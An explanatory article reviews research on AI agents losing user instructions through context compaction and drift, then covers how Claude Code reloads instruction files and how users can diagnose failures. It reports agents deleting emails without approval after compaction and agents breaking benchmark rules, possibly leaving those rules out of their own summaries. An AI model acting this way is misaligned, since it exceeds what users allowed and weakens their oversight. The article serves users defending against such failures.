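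The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message, so they provide somewhat less evidence than 100 independent sessions would.

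The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%). In the other 47, the agent deleted none, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that the instruction was missing.

Repeating the instruction didn't restore full compliance. The summary may be partly why. In one session, it changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, which conflicted with the rule against acting. Repetition still helped. If it takes 15 seconds, doing it in 100 sessions takes 25 minutes and, on these results, prevents unapproved deletions in 17 of them. That saves time overall if each incident would take more than about a minute and a half to fix.

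Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long histories of ordinary chat, tool use and web research, then compacted the histories in several ways. They used gpt-oss-120b with two summary prompts, as well as Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-5.4-mini. One simpler method kept only the last five turns, and another deleted words that a small model judged unnecessary. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. The simpler methods lost nearly all constraints placed at the start of the history, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of history and the prompt.

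With 10,000 tokens of tool use in the history, the compactors kept up to about 90% of the constraints, but they kept a smaller share as histories grew to 100,000 tokens. A test with a short history can therefore make an instruction seem much more likely to survive compaction than it is.

Changing the wording of a constraint helped, but not enough for summaries to keep it reliably. With one of the gpt-oss prompts, summaries of the tool-use histories kept 24.4% of plainly worded constraints and 38.3% of those that began "This is an important constraint". Adding "For the rest of this session" had a similar effect, and using both phrases added little. Repeating a constraint throughout the conversation also helped, up to about 30 repetitions, but most people wouldn't want to type it nearly that many times.

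Keeping the constraints out of the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message, copy any constraints into a separate list, and add the list after the summary. The lists contained between 90.3% and 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the kind of history. In a test with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. In real use, somebody would also have to remove constraints the user had withdrawn, or the list would fill up with stale instructions.

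In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that seven models never broke a rule while it was visible but broke it in 30% of episodes after compaction.

### Agents finish the task but lose the rules

Most of the compactors that Wang and colleagues tested were small or open models, and their histories were partly artificial. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) used stronger agents and longer tasks. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three benchmarks, which involved replicating research papers, rebuilding programs without seeing their source code, and improving small language models through further training.

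The study varied how full the context window could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, compared with two or fewer at the highest. Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at replicating papers when compaction was frequent, scoring 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Gemini rarely filled enough of its window to trigger compaction, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of compaction. The study covered only a few tasks from each benchmark, and the scores for training small models varied too much to support a conclusion.

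The rules fared much worse than the scores. In the program-building tasks, the first message gave agents three rules: not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. The summaries left out rules even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

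Summaries by Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. After ten compactions, about 36% of the rules were left. Fewer than 3% would have been left if every summary had dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first one did. The difference is probably because some models preserved the rules much more consistently than others.

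In the runs where agents broke the rules, they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules didn't cause them to start cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to include it in its summary, so the cheating could be a cause of the loss.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, the collection by Baumann and colleagues. One model extracted 269 constraints users had given before a compaction, and another checked whether each appeared in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall, but they lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to avoid, about six times the 6.2% loss rate for feature requirements.

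Salle and colleagues attribute the good benchmark scores to what agents can recover from their files. An agent that forgets it was building a search page can find the half-finished page on disk. It can't recover the instruction "Don't touch the payment code" this way, because obeying it leaves no trace in the files. An agent can therefore finish the job from a summary that omits the limits the user set.

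The 81% isn't directly comparable to the 17% that Wang and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different situations. Wang and colleagues placed a constraint largely unrelated to the conversation at the start of a very long history, whereas the constraints in SWE-chat came from users directing the work, and many described the product itself. The summaries also came from different models. Some of the instructions lost from the SWE-chat sessions may have already served their purpose, and nobody measured whether losing them affected the result.

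### What the software reloads after compaction

Compaction summarises the conversation, but the agent software can load stored files again in full. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles each carrier as follows:

| Where the instruction is | What happens after compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Stays unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md at the top of the project, and rules without a path pattern | Claude Code reloads them from disk |
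| Claude Code's own notes (auto memory) | Claude Code reloads them from disk, up to the usual limit |
| Path-scoped rules, and CLAUDE.md files in lower folders | Gone until the agent works with a matching file again |
| Skills already used in the session | Claude Code reloads up to 5,000 tokens of each and 25,000 in total, dropping the oldest first |
| A message typed in the chat | Survives only if the summary includes it |
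| Hooks | Keep running, because they are programs and not text in the context window |

An instruction in a file at the top of the project therefore returns after compaction in its original wording, even if the summary leaves it out. This matters most for rules about how to work and what to avoid, and in sessions long enough to need compaction. In a ten-minute session, the same rule typed in the chat would probably last just as long.

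Saving a rule in a path-scoped file gives less protection. This rarely matters for "Store amounts of money as whole cents", because the rule comes back when the agent next works in the billing folder. It matters more for a rule like "List every changed billing file in your final reply." If compaction happens after the last billing edit, the agent may not open another matching file, so the rule may be missing when it writes that reply. If a rule has to survive compaction, Anthropic recommends moving it to the main CLAUDE.md or removing its path pattern.

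Long skills have a similar weakness. When Claude Code reloads one, it keeps the beginning and cuts off the rest, so the author should put the most important steps first.

An instruction that applies only to the current session may not be worth putting in a file. Claude Code users can instead run `/compact` themselves and specify what to keep, as in `/compact keep my instruction not to touch the payment code`. Wang and colleagues found that a summary prompt aimed at constraints kept more of them, but still fewer than 40% in long chats, so users should repeat an important rule after compaction. Starting a new session between unrelated tasks, or having a helper agent read large files, makes compaction less frequent.

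The typical symptom is a rule that holds for a long time and then suddenly fails. Claude Code displays "Conversation compacted" when it compacts the history, so the user can check whether the first violation came before or after. To test this directly, the user can give the instruction in a trial session, run `/compact`, and then make a request to which the rule applies. If the session is short, only a failure is informative, because short histories lose fewer constraints.

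An instruction that survives compaction isn't always followed either. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file, which Tom's Hardware notes would effectively survive compaction. But the agent in the inbox experiment still deleted emails in 13 sessions where the rule had just been repeated. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting emails, it is safer to withhold permission or block the action with a hook.

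### Instructions that lose influence in a long conversation

An instruction can stay in the context window word for word and still have less effect as the conversation grows, which researchers call drift. Violations become more frequent with no compaction message or helper agent to explain them, as in the decline McMillan noticed within coding sessions.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that drift levelled off rather than getting steadily worse, as many people assume it does. In one test, the researchers told models to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, then made conflicting requests such as "make it more conversational". In another, the models played customers with a particular goal, talking to a shop's or airline's assistant. After each turn, the researchers measured how far a model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference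 model.

If D is this difference, they modelled its change from one turn to the next as:

Change in D = a + bD

When b is negative, a large difference tends to shrink and a small one tends to grow, so D settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that level was an estimated 20.4. It fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, the models were fairly small or old, and a difference from GPT-4.1 doesn't necessarily mean the model broke a rule. Random variation also tends to make b negative, because an unusually high measurement is likely to be followed by a lower one. Drift can also level off after the instruction has become useless. In the experiment by Kariyappa and Suh, Gemma 4 never followed its English-only rule after eight unrelated exchanges.

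*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with stronger models and longer conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 played students with ADHD who told a friend about their day at school, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. All four models rated how strongly each student displayed 18 symptoms, so the raters always included the model that had played the student. The researchers tested several ways of keeping the models in character against a baseline with no intervention.

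| What the model received during the conversation | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to follow its original description | 22–27% |
| The full description again | 35–38% |
| A specific correction based on its recent behaviour | 87% |

None of the methods eliminated drift, and there was no evidence that intervening only after signs of drift worked better than intervening on a fixed schedule. The advantage of specific corrections may be smaller in practice, because the model that wrote them could see the same symptom scores that the researchers used to measure success. Playing a student also differs from following a rule about debug files, so the percentages may not apply to coding.

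Still, the comparison suggests that a user should describe what went wrong and how to fix it instead of writing "Remember my rules." An example is "You left `parse_test.py` behind, so delete it and check for other temporary files." But each correction takes effort that the stored instruction was supposed to save. If corrections become frequent, starting a new session may be quicker, since it clears the old conversation and reloads the instruction file. If the agent then follows the rule, the length of the conversation was probably the problem, provided it had not been compacted.

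### Finding the cause

A user who notices that a rule has stopped working can narrow down the cause as follows:

1. **Repeat the request in a new session.** Use the same folder, model and settings, and try it three times. Agents in the diagnostic by Zhou and colleagues broke 45% of the written rules they had received, so a single failure proves little. At that rate, three independent failures in a row would occur only about 9% of the time.
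2. **If the rule keeps failing, check that the text is there.** Look at the list of loaded files, or put a test word on the last line. If the text is missing, check the file name, folder, path pattern and size. For a memory, mention its subject in the request.
3. **If the text is there, stop looking for a loss.** The wording may be unclear, another rule may conflict with it, or the agent may need an automatic check.
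4. **If the rule works in the new session, find the first violation in the old one.** See whether a helper agent did that part of the work, or whether it came after a compaction message. If neither applies and violations became more frequent, drift is the likely cause.
5. **Test the repair under the conditions that caused the failure.** A rule that disappeared during compaction needs a test long enough to trigger compaction. For an agent that can delete emails, use a copy of a large inbox, or an account where the agent has no permission to delete.
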